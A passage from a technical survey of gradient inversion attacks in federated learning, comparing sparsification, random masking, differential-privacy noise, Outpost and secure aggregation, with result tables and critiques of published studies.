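Other generative attacks also assume a server that observes gradients without changing the model. Qian and colleagues' attack lost only 6% of its score at $p = 0.9$. They concluded that the largest gradient values, which magnitude pruning keeps, are decisive for the reconstruction. They also found that the attack's results depend heavily on the image the search starts from.

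A generator is less useful if its training data did not resemble the private data. *GIFD: A Generative Gradient Inversion Method with Feature Domain Optimization* (2023) tries to overcome this by searching the generator's intermediate layers as well as its input, which can produce images that the generator would not normally make. The paper reports much better results than earlier attacks when the private data is unlike the generator's training set, and includes sparsification among the defences it tests.

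Text makes it easier to separate recovery from guessing. On the short sentences of CoLA, Wu and colleagues' attack was 20 points more accurate at $p = 0.99$ when trained on real sentences than on random words. Up to 20 points of its accuracy may therefore come from knowledge of typical sentences rather than from the gradient.

### Where sparsification still reduced quality

Even mask-aware attacks recover less from some sparsified gradients than from full ones. On LeNet, the SSIM of Learning to Invert on single images fell from 0.845 to 0.378 at $p = 0.99$. The attack's network had been trained on gradients with the same kind of gaps, so it did not treat the zeros as true gradient values. The client sent far fewer values than the image has unknowns, and much of the detail was probably missing from the message. On ResNet-20, where many more values survived, SSIM fell only from 0.417 to 0.349.

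Luo and colleagues found smaller but consistent losses in their main evaluation, which also assumes the attacker knows the defence. The image figures are PSNR in decibels, where higher means more leakage. The figures for motion-sensor recordings and spoken keywords are mean squared errors, where lower means more leakage.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | Handwritten letters | Motion sensors | Spoken keywords |
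|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9 dB | 36.9 dB | 0.195 | 0.098 |
| Magnitude pruning | 19.3 dB | 35.8 dB | 0.293 | 0.164 |
| Soteria | 24.1 dB | 37.1 dB | 0.249 | 0.139 |
| Dual pruning | 21.1 dB | 33.6 dB | 0.225 | 0.107 |

Magnitude pruning lowered the quality of the CIFAR-10 reconstructions by almost 5 dB, although an LPIPS of 0.32 suggests that many remained recognisable. On handwritten letters, it lowered the quality by only 1 dB. Soteria gave no protection on either image dataset, which is expected if the attacker can ignore the protected layer and use the others.

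Pruning helped more with sensor and sound data. It raised the mean squared error by half for motion recordings and by two-thirds for spoken keywords. For the keywords, it did almost as well as Luo and colleagues' own defence, with an error of 0.164 compared with 0.168. But this measure doesn't show whether a listener could still make out the keyword, so the practical benefit is uncertain.

The client's choice of which values to withhold matters even when the attacker knows the mask. In Gu and colleagues' selective encryption tests, hiding the largest values made reconstructions worse even though the attacker left those values out of the comparison. The weak results for dual pruning on MNIST may therefore not apply to harder images or to a client that withholds more of the large values. *ARES*, which attacked larger batches, also produced worse reconstructions when fewer values survived.

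## Sparsification compared with added noise

Sparsification omits some gradient values and sends the rest unchanged, while a noise defence sends every value with a random error added. Both reduce the model's accuracy, and they can look equally effective against a weak attack. But unlike sparsification alone, noise of the right size, added in the right way, provides a guarantee against every attack, including those not yet invented.

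### Clipping, noise and the privacy budget

Differentially private training usually works like this:

1. The client computes the gradient of each example separately.
2. It clips each gradient. If the length exceeds a fixed bound $C$, the client scales the whole gradient down to length $C$.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients in the batch, then adds a random number to every entry, from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma C$.
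4. It divides by the batch size $B$ and trains on the result.
5. It adds the privacy cost of this step to a running total, and stops when the total reaches the privacy budget.

In one line, steps 2 to 4 are

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

Clipping comes first because noise can only hide a change of known size. After clipping, adding or removing one example moves the sum by at most $C$. For a single step and a cost $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, Wei and colleagues give the standard condition in their 2023 paper:

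$$\sigma > \frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\delta = 0.00001$, this means $\sigma > 4.84/\varepsilon$.

The eight-number gradient from earlier, (8, −5, 3, −2, 1, 1, −0.5, 0.5), has a length of 10.2. With $C = 4$, the client multiplies every entry by 0.39, so the 8 becomes 3.1. For $\varepsilon = 0.8$, $\sigma$ has to be about 6, so the noise has a standard deviation of 24 and the message is almost pure noise. Training works only because the noise in different messages partly cancels. Averaging over 1,000 clients reduces the noise's standard deviation to about 0.76 per entry, while the part of the gradient that the clients share stays the same size.

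Clipping without noise hides very little, because it changes the length of a single example's gradient but not its direction. Geiping and colleagues' attack compares only directions.

The bound $C$ needs tuning. If it is too small, clipping removes useful differences between examples and shrinks the update, but raising it increases the noise. With $\sigma = 6$ on CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues measured an accuracy of 27.2% at $C = 0.1$, 63.3% at $C = 4$ and 32.6% at $C = 16$, compared with 67.4% without privacy.

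Privacy loss accumulates over training. By the formula, one step with $\sigma = 6$ gives a loss of about 0.81, so simple addition over 10,000 steps gives a useless total of about 8,000. Tighter accounting greatly reduces this total, as does drawing each batch at random, because an observer then does not know whether a given record took part in a given step. Wei and colleagues trained for 100 rounds of 100 local steps and computed a total of 0.82. Their calculation treats the choice of clients and batches as one random draw from everybody's data. This is appropriate for an outsider who sees the shared model, but a server that receives each update separately knows which clients took part, so the privacy loss to the server must be calculated separately.

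At that budget, accuracy fell from 98.0% to 95.6% on MNIST and by about four points on CIFAR-10. These losses are modest, but the networks were small and 100 clients took part in each round.

The protection from noise also depends on who adds it and when. If the server adds it, the server has already seen the clean update. If the client adds noise only to its finished update, the server never sees clean values, but an intruder on the device can still copy the gradients of single examples during local training. Wei and colleagues' attack reconstructed MNIST digits almost perfectly from such gradients, but it failed when the client added noise at every local step.

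### Why a mask gives no guarantee

Suppose that removing one record changes the third entry of a gradient from 3 to 4, and the client applies a random mask. Take $S$ to be all messages with a 3 in the third position. With the record, the client sends such a message with probability $1-p$. Without it, the client never does. The definition of differential privacy then requires

$$1-p \le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot 0 + \delta$$

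If masking drops each gradient entry independently with probability $p$ and adds no noise, a single entry that differs between two datasets survives with probability $1-p$ and reveals which dataset was used. $\delta$ therefore has to be at least $1-p$, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$. A real record changes nearly all $d$ entries, and any one survivor is enough to distinguish the datasets, so $\delta$ has to be at least about $1-p^d$. For a LeNet with 15,000 parameters and $p = 0.99$, this bound is practically 1, and a differential privacy guarantee with $\delta = 1$ gives no protection.

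Top-k is even worse because it is deterministic, so the same gradient always produces the same message. If two datasets lead to different messages, each message has probability 1 under one dataset and 0 under the other. Any deterministic rule therefore fails to provide differential privacy unless it sends the same message for every dataset. Gradient Dropout, which mixes real values with decoys, also fails because the real values are exact apart from a known factor.

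Adding noise to the values that top-k has selected does not fix the privacy problem, because their positions still depend on the private data. The client can instead add noise to the whole gradient before selecting. Anything computed from a differentially private result keeps the same guarantee, as long as the computation does not use the private data again. But with noise of 24 and no true entry above 3.1, top-k mostly selects the entries with the largest noise rather than those with the largest true values.

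### Noise chosen by rule of thumb

Many tests of noise as a defence simply add a chosen level of noise to the gradient and check whether an attack still works. Zhu and colleagues did this on CIFAR-100 when they introduced DLG, and judged by eye whether the reconstructed images were recognisable.

| Noise scale | Accuracy, Gaussian noise | Accuracy, Laplacian noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 76.3% | 76.3% | succeeded |
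| 0.0001 | 75.6% | 75.6% | succeeded |
| 0.001 | 73.3% | 73.4% | succeeded, with artefacts |
| 0.01 | 45.3% | 46.2% | failed |
| 0.1 | 1% or less | 1% or less | failed |

The noise that stopped the attack lowered accuracy by 31 points, a heavy loss for stopping an early attack. A scale between 0.001 and 0.01, a range that was not tested, may well have stopped it with a much smaller loss. It is also unclear how much noise the clients added, because the text calls the scale a variance. If that is right, a scale of 0.01 means a standard deviation of 0.1.

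Without a clipping bound, none of these settings has an $\varepsilon$, and the numbers don't transfer to other models. Kim and Park found that noise of 0.05 hardly affected reconstructions of CIFAR-10 images. In the dual-pruning study, noise of 0.01 cut accuracy to 76.01% and did not stop a malicious server. A noise level is hard to interpret without knowing the gradient's norm and how many clients the server averages over.

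Some defences scale the noise to the gradient automatically, which improves accuracy but can break the privacy guarantee. Wei and colleagues' method sets the noise according to the longest clipped gradient in the current batch. This raised accuracy on LFW from 64.9% to 68.3%, close to the 69.5% reached without privacy. But removing the record with the longest gradient lowers the noise on the whole batch, and a server can estimate how noisy a message is. The noise level therefore reveals information about that record, and the quoted privacy budget of 0.64 does not account for this leak.

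Ren and Zhang's defence, NODE, has the same problem more clearly. It adds noise at right angles to the gradient and scales it so that the cosine between the true and the noisy gradient is constant. If the cosine is 0.2, for example, the noisy gradient is always exactly five times as long as the true one, so the server can compute the true length. Ren and Zhang state a theorem that NODE has the same privacy budget as ordinary differentially private training, provided no example's gradient is much longer than the average gradient. This cannot be strictly true, because if removing a record changes the gradient's length at all, the messages possible with the record and those possible without it do not overlap. NODE may still be a good practical defence, but, like a mask, it has to be judged by how well it resists attacks.

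### Is random masking nearly free?

Kim and Park compared noise with three other defences and favoured random masking. They attacked a ResNet-18 using iDLG with Adam in place of its usual optimiser. The attack tended to darken the images, so they made 20 brighter copies of each reconstruction and kept the best SSIM score. This was sensible because some reconstructions that looked like failures were just too dark.

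The setting in the table is the standard deviation for noise and $p$ for pruning and masking. Clipping here caps individual values rather than scaling down the whole gradient, so a setting of 0.995 caps the largest 0.5% in each layer.

| Defence | Setting | CIFAR-10 | LFW | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Random masking | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Random masking | 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
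| Random masking | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Magnitude pruning | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Magnitude pruning | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Magnitude pruning | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Clipping | 0.999 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| Clipping | 0.995 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Clipping | 0.990 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Noise | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Noise | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Noise | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.38 |

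Random masking at $p = 0.4$ scored between 0.10 and 0.16, while magnitude pruning at 0.95 still scored between 0.18 and 0.36. For the accuracy test, ten clients trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 25 rounds. Kim and Park divided the data evenly or unevenly and had the server take either the mean or the median of the clients' values. In all four combinations, the accuracy curves for masking at 0.4 and clipping at 0.995 stayed close to the curve without a defence. Noise of 0.25 and pruning at 0.9 did clearly worse, by up to about ten points, although both protected the images less. Pruning was less accurate than noise when the server used the median, but more accurate when it used the mean.

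The clipping rows give reason to doubt the apparent result that withholding 40% of the values at random stops the attack with almost no downside. At 0.995, the client sends 99.5% of its values exactly, yet SSIM on CIFAR-10 still drops from 1.00 to 0.12. The capped values all share the largest absolute value in their layer, so an attacker could easily spot them, leave them out and match the rest. The capped 0.5% is very unlikely to have held the information needed to reconstruct the image, so evidently a few wrong target values were enough to make the attack fail.

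Random masking at $p = 0.4$ creates far more wrong targets. Kim and Park do not describe changing iDLG's objective for any of the defences. Their masked values are NaN, which cannot be used in a squared distance, so the attack presumably used zeros or some other substitute. A client training a ResNet-18 would still send about 6.6 million correct values, more than 2,000 for each unknown pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image. Luo and colleagues' adaptive attack recovered clear MNIST digits from a tenth of a gradient, although those were the largest values.

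This also explains the odd result that randomly masking 40% of the values protects better than pruning 95% of them. Pruning has to withhold far more values than random masking to move the message equally far from the true gradient, and that distance hinders only an attack that treats the zeros as real gradient values.

Kim and Park also do not give the number of test images. On LFW, leakage rose from 0.34 to 0.44 when $p$ went from 0.2 to 0.3, and on MNIST leakage was higher with a little noise than with no defence. Differences of 0.1 therefore seem quite possible by chance, although the drop from 1.00 to 0.13 on CIFAR-10 is too large to explain that way.

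It is also unclear whether the client masked parameters or gradients. In the pseudocode, the client alters its trained parameters, but iDLG works on gradients. Altering parameters harms pruning most, since setting 90% of them to zero wipes out most of the model. Noise of 0.25 is also very large compared with typical weights. If the accuracy test followed the pseudocode and the leakage test altered gradients, the two tests evaluated different defences, and the comparison makes pruning and noise look worse than it should. The two tests used different networks in any case, and the ResNet-18 is about 40 times the size of the ResNet-20.

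The privacy half of the claim lacks support, but the accuracy result for masking is believable. With ten clients and $p = 0.4$, the server still averages about six values for each parameter, which is much like training with six clients instead of ten.

### Noise and pruning against stronger attacks

An ordinary attack handles noise better than it handles zeros. If the client adds independent noise with standard deviation $s$ to each of $d$ entries, the expected squared distance between the message $\tilde g$ and a dummy gradient $g'$ is

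$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g' - \tilde g\rVert^2 = \lVert g' - g\rVert^2 + d s^2$$

The last term is the same for every image, so on average the private image is still the best match, and the attacker doesn't need a correction like the mask-aware objective. If an ordinary search fails, that is therefore somewhat better evidence that noise protects the image than that a mask does, although the search can also fail because it gets stuck.

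If an attacker only has to choose between two candidate images whose gradients lie a distance $D$ apart, picking the closer one gives the wrong answer with probability $\Phi(-D/2s)$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise on each entry and $\Phi$ is the area under the bell curve up to that point. With $s = 0.1$, the attacker errs 16% of the time at $D = 0.2$ and about once in 700 tries at $D = 0.6$. These error rates don't depend on the number of parameters. Noise of 0.1 on each of LeNet's 15,000 entries has a total length of about 12, but nearly all of it points in directions that don't make the two images harder to tell apart. Under calibrated noise with $\sigma = 6$, the attacker errs 47% of the time even when the two gradients differ by the full clipping bound.

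Wu and colleagues tested a noise level of 0.1, which earlier work had considered sufficient. On LeNet with single images, it raised the mean squared error of Geiping and colleagues' attack from 0.022 to 0.150 and that of GI-GIP from 0.001 to 0.124. Both resulting errors are worse than that of guessing a plain average picture. Wu and colleagues' own attack, trained on noisy gradients of public images, reached an error of 0.012 and an SSIM of 0.64. Under top-k at $p = 0.99$, its results were worse, at 0.029 and 0.38. Noise therefore appeared to be the better defence against the older attacks, but top-k appeared better against the learned attack. On ResNet-20 the two defences were about equal, with errors of 0.021 for noise and 0.023 for top-k.

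The results on text were mixed. On sentences from CoLA, 54.0% of tokens were recoverable with noise of 0.001, and 58.9% with pruning at 0.99. On the Wikipedia passages, the attack trained on random words recovered 90.3% of tokens under noise of 0.01, close to the 91.1% recovered without a defence, and 86.2% under pruning. Wu and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of models trained with either defence, so these results don't show which one protects more for the same loss of accuracy.

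Ren and Zhang measured both sparsification and added noise. Three simulated clients trained a ResNet-18 with one local step per round, using sigmoid instead of ReLU to make the attacks easier. Ren and Zhang call their noise defence differentially private training but report no privacy budget, so the noise levels are best read as rough guides. The DGGI attack uses a diffusion model, and the CI-Net attack searches the parameters of a large generator network. The leakage columns give SSIM.

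| Defence | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Geiping and colleagues | DGGI | CI-Net | Chest X-ray accuracy | CI-Net on X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 91.2% | 0.95 |
| Magnitude pruning, p = 0.9 | 89.7% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.85 | 86.1% | 0.36 |
| Noise of 0.001 | 87.1% | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 85.2% | 0.80 |
| Noise of 0.004 | 85.1% | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 85.0% | 0.18 |
| NODE, cosine 0.2 | 90.3% | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 89.8% | 0.29 |

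Against the first two attacks, pruning leaked less than noise and reduced accuracy less. Noise protected better against CI-Net, which rebuilt CIFAR-10 images almost completely from a tenth of the gradient but did far worse under noise of 0.004. Pruning more heavily may close the gap. At $p = 0.99$, CI-Net's reconstructions scored 0.66 on FSIM, another similarity measure where higher means more leakage, compared with 0.68 under noise of 0.004 and 0.91 under pruning at $p = 0.9$. But Ren and Zhang do not report accuracy at $p = 0.99$.

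They also offer an explanation for why noise reduces accuracy more than pruning does. Gradients shrink as training approaches a solution, while the noise stays the same size and eventually exceeds them. For a smooth loss with a single minimum and a fixed learning rate, they prove that noise keeps the loss above its minimum by an amount proportional to the learning rate and the variance of the noise. Under the same conditions, pruning leaves no such gap, provided that the client prunes the gradient of the whole loss. When several clients prune separately without error feedback, training can move away from the minimum, as a three-client example by Beznosikov and colleagues shows.

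### What a large budget still prevents

Budgets below 1 are expensive in larger models, and in practice people often accept much larger ones. Whether those still prevent reconstruction is disputed, and the definition itself gives part of the answer. Let $\kappa$ be the attacker's best chance of producing an acceptable reconstruction without seeing any update. After seeing everything that the guarantee covers, the chance is at most

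$$e^{\varepsilon}\kappa + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 8$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 3,000. If the secret is a random nine-digit number, $\kappa$ is one in a billion, and the attacker's chance stays around one in 100,000, mostly because $\delta$ is 0.00001. If the secret is the answer to a yes-or-no question, $\kappa$ is one half and the bound is useless. The argument for large budgets is that whole records remain very hard to guess even when the chance is multiplied by thousands, and the argument against them is that an attacker rarely needs the whole record. A rough likeness has a much larger $\kappa$ than an exact copy, and good prior knowledge makes it larger again.

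*Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning* provides the main experimental evidence against added noise as a defence. It tested its attack, ROG, on clients that clipped each example's gradient and added noise, with privacy budgets from 1.0 to 108. When the noise had the same norm as the clipped gradient, ROG could still recover most of the structure in the photographs. The recovered images got gradually worse as the noise increased, but some structure remained even when the noise had ten times the gradient's norm. By then, the accuracy of a model trained on CIFAR-10 had already dropped severely. The paper concludes that differential privacy may not protect attributes such as the pixels of an image, and that an attack's success is partly a matter of judgement.

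The privacy budgets reported for these tests are hard to trust. The paper pairs the strongest noise with a budget of 108 and the weakest with 1.0, which is presumably backwards. Even with the pairing reversed, the noise is much weaker than the formula requires. Noise ten times as long as the gradient, spread over 15,000 entries, comes to about 8% of the gradient's length per entry. For a single example and a single step, $\varepsilon = 1$ requires noise per entry of 484% of the clipping bound, which is at least as long as the clipped gradient. Batch averaging and random sampling would have to account for the difference.

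Wei and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that differentially private noise defeats reconstruction, but they tested privacy budgets below 1 and added noise at each step with a norm hundreds of times that of a clipped gradient. They also used an older attack that stopped after 300 iterations. The two papers therefore tested largely different conditions, since the other showed that a stronger attack recovers some information despite light noise. Wei and colleagues also warn that privacy parameters tuned for accuracy do not always stop gradient inversion.

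Because a better attack recovered so much more at 0.1 than older ones had, Wu and colleagues suggest that real leakage may be closer to the theoretical limit than people had assumed. This is a warning to anyone who relies on a large budget because current attacks fail against it. The bound with $\kappa$ is safer to plan around, but for images it protects exact pixels much better than general content.

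### Adding noise to a sparsified gradient

A random mask can reduce the noise needed for each value, an idea known as sparsification-amplified privacy. The mask keeps about $\sqrt{1-p}$ of the gradient's length, so the client can lower the clipping bound from $C$ to $\sqrt{1-p}\,C$ without clipping much more of the gradient. The noise shrinks in the same proportion. At $p = 0.99$, the standard deviation of 24 from the earlier example falls to 2.4.

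The guarantee is the same as for a full gradient with the same $\sigma$, under these conditions:

- The client draws the mask without looking at the data. The server may know the mask.
- The client clips each example's gradient after masking. If it clips only before, all of the gradient's length could happen to lie in the surviving positions, and the noise has to stay at 24.
- The client adds fresh noise to every surviving entry, including those whose true value is zero.
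- The client counts the cost of every round.

Rescaling cancels the reduction in noise from random masking. To keep the average update the right size, the server has to divide the surviving values by $1-p$, which raises the noise from 2.4 to 240. Only 1% of the positions carry this noise, so its mean square over the whole gradient is $0.01 \times 240^2 = 24^2$, the same as without the mask. The random gaps add further error. If the server does not rescale, the noise stays low, but each round makes less progress, and the extra rounds use up more of the privacy budget. By this calculation, random masking gives no better accuracy for a given privacy guarantee, but it makes the client's upload about 100 times smaller with little or no loss of privacy.

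A better choice of positions could improve the signal-to-noise ratio. If 1% of the positions contain 60% of the gradient's squared length, a client that sends only those loses 40% of the signal energy but removes 99% of the noise energy. The client must choose the positions without consulting the private data again. It can use public data, or noisy updates from earlier rounds that the privacy guarantee already covers.

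Error feedback makes it harder to limit the privacy loss for each record. The client stores the values it leaves out of one message and sends them later, when they still depend on the old examples. One record therefore affects many messages, and the client has to count each of them against that record's privacy budget. If the server keeps the error memory instead and computes it only from the noisy messages, the privacy guarantee is unaffected.

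### Outpost

The defence called Outpost also combines pruning with noise, but makes no claim to differential privacy. It comes from Wang, Hugh and Li, in *More than Enough is Too Much*, who argue that gradient inversion is so weak in realistic training that a light defence is enough. At local step $i$, the client does the following:

1. With probability $1/(1+0.1i)$, go on to alter the gradient. Otherwise leave it as it is. The first step is always altered.
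2. In each layer, set the smallest 80% of the gradient entries to zero.
3. Estimate how important each parameter is from its average squared gradient, known as the empirical Fisher information, and pick the top 40% in the layer.
4. Add Gaussian noise to those entries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 times the variance of the layer's weights.

The noise depends on the weights because the researchers found that models with widely spread initial weights leak more. It decays in step 1 because they found that further local steps make attacks harder anyway. In their training test, each client held 500 CIFAR-10 images and took about 80 local steps, so it would have altered about 22 gradients and used the rest unchanged. The server receives the sum of all the steps, in which few entries stay at zero. This leaves almost no mask for an attacker to account for, and the method provides little defence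 beyond the first steps.

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 2.19%, whereas Laplacian noise with a variance of 0.1 left 83.1% of the original accuracy. To make the attack as easy as possible in the leakage test, Wang and colleagues used a single local step and widely spread weights. On single EMNIST characters, Geiping and colleagues' attack reached an SSIM of 0.32 under pruning at 0.8, 0.065 under noise and 0.016 under Outpost. On single CIFAR-10 images, all three defences kept the SSIM below 0.04.

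These two tests involved very different amounts of noise. In a layer with 768 inputs, weights drawn from the wide range of −0.5 to 0.5 have a variance of 0.083, so Outpost adds noise of 0.067. With the default initial weights in PyTorch, a common training library, the variance is about 0.0004 and the noise is about 0.00035, roughly 190 times smaller. If the accuracy test started from default weights, as realistic training would, it measured the loss of accuracy from a much weaker defence than the one in the leakage test.

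Wang and colleagues prove that training with Outpost converges, assuming smooth losses with a single minimum, gradients of limited size and variance, clients of equal size and a decreasing learning rate. In the proof, they count the noise once per layer instead of once per entry and leave out the error from pruning, so the correct bound is much looser than the published one. They give no theorem about privacy.

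In Ren and Zhang's later test, accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped to 61.7% with Outpost, and CI-Net still reached an SSIM of 0.94. Their clients took one local step per round, so the decay never took effect and Outpost altered every gradient, which may explain the loss of accuracy. The leakage is less certain, because the same reconstructions scored only 0.64 on FSIM, well below those from plain pruning at $p = 0.9$. On chest X-rays, Outpost kept accuracy at 87.9%, but CI-Net reached an SSIM of 0.92, compared with 0.36 under plain pruning.

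## Choosing and testing a setting for a real deployment

A mask carries no mathematical guarantee, so evidence that a setting is safe has to come from attacking it, on the deployment's own kind of model and data. The work goes in this order:

1. State who the attacker is, what they receive and what they already know.
2. Choose the masking rule.
3. Set an accuracy budget, meaning the largest loss of accuracy that the project can accept.
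4. Find the largest $p$ within that budget.
5. Attack the model at that $p$.
6. Accept the setting, strengthen it and test again, or reject it.

Choosing the largest acceptable $p$ before running any attack saves effort, because if that value fails the test, every smaller one would fail too. A smaller $p$ gives the attacker more values, and in a single round the attacker can always discard the extra ones.

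### What the attacker receives and knows

Du and colleagues sort the assumptions behind published attacks into six levels, which make a useful checklist:

- level 0: the gradient, the model, the size of the inputs and the number of examples
- level 1: general knowledge, for example that neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to match
- level 2: enough similar data to train an image generator
- level 3: the client's training settings, such as its learning rate and batch size
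- level 4: the batch-normalisation statistics of the private data
- level 5: the power to tamper with the model

They consider levels 0 and 1 easy to meet, levels 2 to 4 strong assumptions, and level 5 unrealistic, but a particular deployment can be quite different. In standard federated averaging, every client uses the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes, so whoever runs the server normally knows them. A hospital that runs the server for a group of hospitals has scans similar to those of the other hospitals. Clients decide whether level 4 is met, since they can withhold the statistics.

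Level 5 depends on the client software. *Hear No Evil* argues that its parameter check can catch every known attack of this kind. But the check protects only clients that run it, and it helps little if the server's operator also writes the client software.

The attacker may also be another client. Huang and colleagues point out that a client can attempt gradient inversion on the updated model the server sends back, even if all clients encrypt their updates.

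### Secure aggregation and separate masks

Du and colleagues regard secure aggregation as an effective defence against an honest-but-curious server with no other information, but one with high overhead. The server has to attack the sum of the updates as if it were the gradient of one large batch. If ten clients each train on 32 images, that batch contains 320.

A malicious server can get around the protocol by sending every client but one a model that produces zero gradients. The sum then equals the remaining client's gradient.

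Sparsification can weaken secure aggregation even when the server is honest. Suppose clients A and B have gradient values of 3 and 5 at some position, and share the random number 7. A adds it and sends 10, B subtracts it and sends −2, and the server gets the correct sum of 8. Now suppose B's sparsification mask drops that position. If B sends nothing, the random number does not cancel and the server gets a meaningless 10. B therefore has to send 0 − 7 = −7, which saves no bandwidth. The server then gets a sum of 3, which is A's private value.

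This happens often when each client draws its own random mask. With $n$ clients, the share of arriving positions that contain only one client's value is

$$\frac{n(1-p)\,p^{\,n-1}}{1-p^{\,n}}$$

For ten clients, this is 60% at $p = 0.9$ and 96% at $p = 0.99$. The server may not know which positions hold a single client's value, but if the clients send the seeds of their masks, it can work out both the positions and which client each value came from. For a ResNet-18 at $p = 0.9$, it would then have more than 400,000 exact values from each client, over 100 for every unknown in a CIFAR-10 image. Sending only the number of contributors per position, so that the server can leave gaps out of the average, also reveals which values come from a single client.

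Using the same random mask for all clients in each round avoids the problem. Each position sent is then summed over all ten clients, so the random numbers cancel and no client has to send the withheld positions. This is harder with top-k because the positions depend on each client's data, and agreeing on a common set would reveal something about that data.

### The masking rule and the accuracy budget

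Random masking is easier to reason about. The positions it selects are unrelated to the data, it can work without error feedback, and it fits secure aggregation. However, few tests have used mask-aware attacks against it. Top-k keeps more accuracy when $p$ is close to 1, but the positions it selects can reveal labels, and error feedback eventually sends much of what the client withheld. With either rule, the client should mask the biases and the last layer too.

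The team should set the accuracy budget from the needs of the application, before seeing any results. It can then find the largest $p$ that meets the budget by training at $p = 0.5$, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, halving the surviving share each time, and then searching between the last value that passes and the first that fails. Each setting needs several runs, because a half-point difference between two single runs may be chance.

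The training data must be split among clients as it will be in the deployment, since pruning can reduce accuracy far more when the data is split than in centralised training.

### What ordinary training conditions contribute

Two studies conclude that gradient inversion poses only a limited danger in realistic training. Du and colleagues call it "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible" in a survey from USENIX Security 2025, and Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about production systems. The table shows how much ordinary conditions can weaken an attack on an unmasked gradient.

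| Condition | Change | Effect on the attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 5 CIFAR-10 images to 50 | LPIPS 0.034 → 0.117; images recovered 67% → 0% | Du and colleagues |
| Local steps | 1 to 8, on eight CIFAR-100 images | LPIPS 0.005 → 0.227 | Du and colleagues |
| Resolution | 32 × 32 pixels to 64 × 64 or more | works well → struggles | Du and colleagues |
| Stage of training | start to about round 15 of 100, VGG-11 | PSNR falls below 10 dB | Du and colleagues |
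| Batch-normalisation statistics | sent to withheld, batches of 32 | best LPIPS 0.18 → 0.29 | Huang and colleagues |

A PSNR of 10 dB is worse than the roughly 12 dB an attacker would get on CIFAR-10 by guessing a plain picture in the dataset's average colour. Du and colleagues found the same pattern in nine image networks. They explain it by showing that the gradient responds more sharply to small changes in the image later in training, so the attacker's search is more likely to get stuck.

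Wang and colleagues add several conditions that laboratory tests usually leave out. Clients in production often start from a pretrained model and use momentum, weight decay and a changing learning rate, all of which make it harder to recover a gradient from an update. A server can avoid this step by replaying the client's training on dummy images, but then it needs to know all these settings, and preferably the labels. Labels are harder to infer when many of a client's images belong to the same class, as they often do in practice.

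Wang and colleagues also report that the published attacks on ResNets depend heavily on an unrealistic setting. The attack code put the client's model into evaluation mode, in which batch-normalisation layers use stored averages instead of the current batch's statistics. Real clients train with the model in training mode.

Neither study shows that light sparsification is enough. In the test by Du and colleagues, the client kept between 60% and 95% of its values, so $p$ was at most 0.4. They counted a defence as acceptable if it lowered accuracy by up to 30%, a loss few projects would accept. Against ROG, the attack that repairs a rough reconstruction with a second network, sparsified ResNet-18 gradients gave an LPIPS of 0.182 on CIFAR-10. Clipping gave 0.177, even though it had almost no effect on the other attacks, so the zeros may have added very little protection. On Swin, a vision transformer,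 ROG reached 0.091 on CIFAR-100 despite sparsification, which is below their 0.1 cut-off for a successful reconstruction.

### Large batches and fully connected layers

Several attacks from 2025 and 2026 succeed on batches far larger than 30. They work under different conditions, and the most important condition is a fully connected layer that receives the private data directly.

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, extend the oldest trick in the field, dividing a neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient:

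1. Do the division for every neuron. If only one image activated the neuron, the result is that image.
2. Run each result through the model with every possible label, and compare the bias gradient it would produce with the one the client sent. A mixture of images fails this check.
3. Subtract the contributions of the genuine images from the gradient. Some neurons that two images had activated now have only one left.
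4. Repeat until no neuron has a single image left.

With 1,000 neurons, an honest-but-curious server recovered 99.7% of the images in ImageNet batches of 64 and 94.7% in batches of 128, but only 17.5% in batches of 256. On MNIST, it recovered 48% in batches of 64 and 2% in batches of 128. A malicious server that adjusted the biases recovered 98.7% of CIFAR-10 images in batches of 350. The attack needs a fully connected first layer with ReLU and a single local step. The tests used randomly initialised weights. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave convolutional first layers and several local steps to future work.

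They did not test it on masked gradients. The check in step 2 needs a complete image, so scattered gaps would probably stop the process early unless several neurons isolate the same image and together supply all its pixels.

The width of the layer also matters. With layers of 1,000 neurons, *SPEAR++* recovered every batch of 65 images but only 41% of batches of 100. With layers of 4,000 neurons, it handled batches of 150. A batch size that protects one network can therefore be too small for a wider one.

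Training the model first does not necessarily help. In *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, Bouros and Liavas (2026) attacked fully connected networks after 20 passes through the data, assuming an honest-but-curious attacker who did not know the labels. Dividing a first-layer neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient can give a mixture of images whose proportions add up to 1. With enough active neurons, these mixtures define a small flat region that contains all the private images, so the attack can concentrate its search there. On CIFAR-10 batches of 32, one version of the attack reached an LPIPS of 0.137 (lower means a closer match), compared with 0.350 for the attack of Geiping and colleagues. On batches of 256, both scored about 0.59.

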